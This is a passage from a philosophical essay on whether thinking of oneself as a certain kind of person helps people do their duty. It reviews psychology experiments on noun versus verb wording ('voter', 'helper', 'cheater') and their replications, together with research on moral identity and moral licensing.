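The frightened witness got into the courtroom by thinking "I am not someone who stays silent", and Velleman's colleague gave up smoking by not thinking of himself as a smoker. But the witness is invented and the colleague is only one man, so they can't show whether such thoughts usually help people do what they ought to do. That is partly a question of fact, and psychologists have studied it by changing a word or two in what they say to people and watching how those people act.

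### Being a voter

In *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (2011), Bryan, Walton and colleagues gave people a ten-question survey about an upcoming election. Some read questions phrased with a noun, such as how important it was to them "to be a voter", while others read the same questions phrased with a verb, "to vote". Earlier research had suggested that people take nouns to describe something more lasting. For instance, someone who calls herself a basketball fan rates her interest as stronger and more stable than if she says she watches basketball a lot. So the noun might make voting look like a chance to be a certain kind of person.

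In the first experiment, with 34 people, those who read the noun "voter" were more interested in registering to vote than those who read the verb "vote" (4.4 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). The other two experiments used official records to check who had voted. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5% with the noun and 81.8% with the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, it was 89.9% with the noun and 79.0% with the verb.

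These effects are very large for one changed word. A single nonpartisan letter typically raises turnout by about half a percentage point, and a phone call from a volunteer by less than three. But the experiments were small. If the two Californian groups were the same size, 42 of 44 people voted in one and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show what the voters were thinking. Bryan and colleagues concluded that people are always managing their self-concepts, "seeking to assume or affirm valued personal identities". On this interpretation, a woman who read the noun voted in order to be a voter, much as Brown visited his friend in order to be a good friend. But the survey might just have reminded her that she was a voter and that the election was tomorrow, which would fit the first-order reading. Or it might have made voting seem more worthwhile,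 without prompting any further thought about herself. Turnout records can't distinguish these possibilities, because she votes in all three cases.

### Larger tests of the same wording

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, tried the ten questions on many more people. Callers telephoned registered voters in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee in the four days before the 2014 primary elections. Turnout was 30.1% among the 2,236 people who heard the noun and 31.1% among the 2,232 who heard the verb. The data were compatible with the noun raising turnout by about two percentage points or lowering it by about four, or with any effect in between. People had still noticed the wording, since those who heard the noun gave more favourable answers about voting on seven of the ten questions.

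The accepted manuscript of *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (2016) compares both surveys with a call that only asked how often people had been to the grocery store. Turnout was 0.9 percentage points higher with the noun survey and 1.3 points higher with the verb survey, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Another, much shorter call told people when the election was, mentioned that many citizens were expected to vote, and asked whether they had known about it. This call raised turnout by 2.1 points.

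Bryan and two of the original co-authors objected that these were the wrong elections. Nearly half the primaries were uncontested, and few people take pride in being a voter when there is only one candidate. In a new survey, people who imagined a close race for governor thought being a voter would be more meaningful than people who imagined an uncompetitive primary did.

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Bryan et al*, answered that the 2011 paper had never mentioned this condition. They added that it is usually harder to raise turnout in a famous election, because most people who can be persuaded to vote are already going to. In California, only 18.2% of those who read the verb did not vote. To raise turnout by almost 14 points, the noun would have had to bring out about three-quarters of the people who would otherwise not have voted. In the districts where a 2014 primary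 was decided by less than five points, the noun still made almost no difference.

Bryan's objection is reasonable as psychology, but it limits how far identity could help people do their duty. If an identity moves people mainly when everyone is talking about it, it will help them little with duties that nobody notices, such as the doctor's duty to a patient who rings at two in the morning.

Before this exchange, in November 2015, Gerber, Huber and Albert Fang had run an online test with 3,078 people during elections for governor in three states and for mayor of Houston. They published the results in 2018 and again reported no benefit from the noun. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main complaints were that some people had taken the survey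 on election day, when they might already have voted or had no time left to vote, and that the statistical model adjusted for 95 other variables, many of them close to duplicates, which can make an estimate unstable.

When Bryan and colleagues looked only at people surveyed the day before the election, and made no such adjustments, the noun group's turnout was 5.8 points higher. To avoid choosing a convenient analysis, they also ran 270 versions that they considered defensible, and the median effect was 3.6 points. They then shuffled the record of who had read which wording 10,000 times, and only 1.5% of the shuffled data sets gave a median that large. Across a wider range of analyses, the median was 4.2 points for people surveyed one or two days before the election, but there was little sign of an effect for those surveyed three days before.

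The complaint about the 95 variables is convincing, but the pattern in the timing is less convincing because nobody had predicted that the effect would last two days but not three. Bryan and colleagues found the pattern with an automated method designed to avoid false patterns, but it still needs testing on other data.

In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) report an online survey of 2,219 registered voters in seven states, conducted the day before the 2016 presidential election. They had registered their analysis plan in advance. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun ("voter"), 78.5% with the verb ("vote") and 77.8% among people asked only about shopping. The reported standard error implies that using the noun instead of the verb probably changed turnout by between −6.5 and +1.3 points. This range excludes both the original effects and the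 4.2 points from the reanalysis, at least as an average over all seven states.

In the three states where the race was close, the noun group was 0.8 points ahead. But only 740 people there had read either wording, and the margin of error was almost six points each way, so an effect of four points remains possible. Some participants may also have voted early. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, lists two replications, both marked as failed, though one is the study that Bryan and colleagues reanalysed.

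The noun "voter" probably has little or no effect on turnout in most elections, and at best it adds a few points in a close one. This is weak evidence against the witness's method. She chose her own sentence, meant it, and used it when she was afraid. The people in these experiments answered a stranger's questions and may have forgotten them by the next day. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (2017) describes an even briefer attempt, in which some Guatemalans filing tax returns had to choose between "I am an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" and "I am a busy taxpayer who declares quickly". The experiment produced null results. Clicking the first option is easy, and a dishonest taxpayer has good reason to do it.

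### Being a helper, and spilling the milk

Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton tried a similar change of wording on 149 children aged three to six, in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"* (2014). An adult talked to some of them about helping and to others about being a helper. The children then had four chances to stop playing and help someone. Those who had heard about being a helper helped more than those who had heard about helping or about neither.

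Asking four-year-olds to "be helpers" may appeal to them as a chance to become something nice, but children that age often fail when they try to help. In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks* (2020), Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied how 139 children aged four and five responded to such failures. In one study, children acted out scenes in which they helped successfully, for instance by pouring milk, and scenes in which they tried to help but spilled it. After the failures, children who had been asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than those asked "to help". In a second study, the children ran into real difficulties while helping, and those asked to "be helpers" were then less willing to help.

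This fits what might have happened if the witness had gone home. A child who spills the milk while trying to be a helper may conclude that she isn't one, whereas a child who was trying to help learns that jugs are heavy. The first child then has less reason to try again, although her help is still needed. The wording that gets a child started may therefore be wrong for keeping her going, and a parent might do well to say "be a helper" at first and "let's help clean this up" after a spill.

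The prospect of an unwelcome identity can also deter people. In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (2013), Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin gave adults a chance to claim money they weren't entitled to. Some had read "Please don't cheat" and others "Please don't be a cheater". The second group claimed less and showed no sign of having cheated at all. The trouble with the voter experiments is a reason not to rely heavily on this result. The second group's restraint does resemble that of someone who says "I couldn't live with myself", and it is ambiguous in the same way. A man who leaves the money alone may be protecting his opinion of himself, or the word "cheater" may have reminded him how bad cheating is.

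### People for whom morality is central

The psychologist Augusto Blasi was interested in long-held identities, which are much more substantial than a sentence in a survey. Vigani (2016) explains Blasi's "self model" in *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, an article in *Ethical Perspectives*. According to the model, people differ in how central morality is to their sense of who they are. One person would feel radically changed if she stopped being compassionate, while another hardly thinks of himself in moral terms. People also differ in which moral qualities they put first, such as fairness or loyalty. As they mature, they partly choose these priorities, and so come to feel responsible for living up to them.

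Blasi thought that a judgment about what is right can remain abstract until a person connects it with herself by judging that she must act on it to stay true to who she is. He called this second judgment a judgment of responsibility. Suppose a cashier gives a customer too much change. If the customer identifies as an honest person, she will probably judge that she has to give it back. If she keeps it, she has to face the possibility that she isn't the honest person she thought she was.

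Vigani uses the model in a debate about whether moral judgments motivate people by themselves or only with the help of some further state, such as a desire. Most people's intuitions are mixed, and Vigani suggests that this is because there are different kinds of moral judgment. A student in an ethics class who concludes that it would be right to push a man off a bridge to save five others need not feel any urge to act, because the student is not in that situation. But "I ought to pay this fine now" is about the person making the judgment and her current situation. Vigani argues that such "here and now" judgments are judgments of responsibility in Blasi's sense, so they always motivate, while other moral judgments may or may not.

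The witness's judgment that she ought to testify was of this kind. If Vigani is right, it gave her some motivation even before she thought about the person she wanted to be. That motivation may not have been enough, since fear can outweigh a motive without removing it.

The model also has the same problem as the Mafioso case. Vigani mentions a used car salesman who is proud of being dishonest and would judge that of course he should keep the extra change. His judgment would be as closely connected to his identity as the honest customer's.

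Some of the evidence for the model comes from studies of people with exceptional moral commitments. Vigani reports that Anne Colby and William Damon found morality to be much more central to these people's sense of themselves than to the average adult's. The people studied also said that acting morally took them little effort, because they felt they had to. The higher-order thought could explain this, but it sounds more like identification in the background. People who are busy seeing what has to be done may rarely think about who they are. And as Vigani notes, these studies show only a correlation. Someone who has run a shelter for thirty years may think of herself as compassionate because of what she has done there.

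Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. This means that of 100 people with an above-average moral identity, about 57 would also behave better than average, compared with 50 if there were no connection. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on what people said about themselves, but those results call for caution because people who like to think they are kind will probably also report many kind acts. It was lowest in studies that used indirect measures or tried to bring moral identity to mind with a prompt. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological characteristics do.

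People who identify with being moral seem to behave somewhat better, but reminding people of a moral identity has less effect. We would expect roughly this pattern if identification mostly works by shaping what a person notices and cares about, but also if good behaviour produces the identity. We can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

### When a good self-image becomes an excuse

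Seeing yourself as a good person might even make you behave worse. In an experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, 2001), people who had been given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Psychologists call this moral licensing. A man who has shown that he isn't sexist may feel free to say something he would otherwise have kept to himself.

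Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero. The methods make different assumptions about which studies go unpublished, so it is hard to say more than that the true effect is probably smaller than 0.31.

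In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), Amanda Rotella and colleagues examined whether licensing depends on an audience. Across 111 experiments, the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations when someone had observed the person's earlier good behaviour, and about 0.14 when nobody had. This suggests that licensing depends mostly on the credit people have earned with others. If so, a private thought such as "being a doctor is who I am" carries less risk of licensing than one might fear. A doctor would be more likely to excuse herself from the next call if her village had been praising her for the last one.

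### How observers judge inner conflict

While all these experiments are about what people do, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom studied how observers judge people in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016). They described pairs of characters who both did the right thing. One had no wish to do otherwise, while the other had to overcome an immoral desire. Adults tended to think the character who overcame the desire was morally better. Children between three and eight preferred the one who never had it.

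Aristotle would have agreed with the children. That alone doesn't make the adults wrong, but it shows why a count of opinions can't settle who deserves admiration. If most adults in a survey admire the character who struggled, we still need to know why. They may assume he faced a harder situation, in which case Philippa Foot could agree with them. Or they may be impressed by his willpower and overlook what his desire to do something nasty reveals about his character. Such ratings are good evidence of what people find admirable, and a philosopher who disagrees with nearly everyone should probably check her reasoning. But people could all be mistaken, as they have been about many moral questions.

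The ratings also concern temptation, which someone can overcome without thinking about who she is. To learn what observers think of identification, researchers would have to describe two witnesses who are equally frightened and give the same evidence. One walks into court thinking of the defendant, and the other thinking of the kind of person she wants to be. Observers might well prefer the first. They might change their minds if they learned that the second had thought of the defendant all night, and needed to think of who she wanted to be only as she walked into court.
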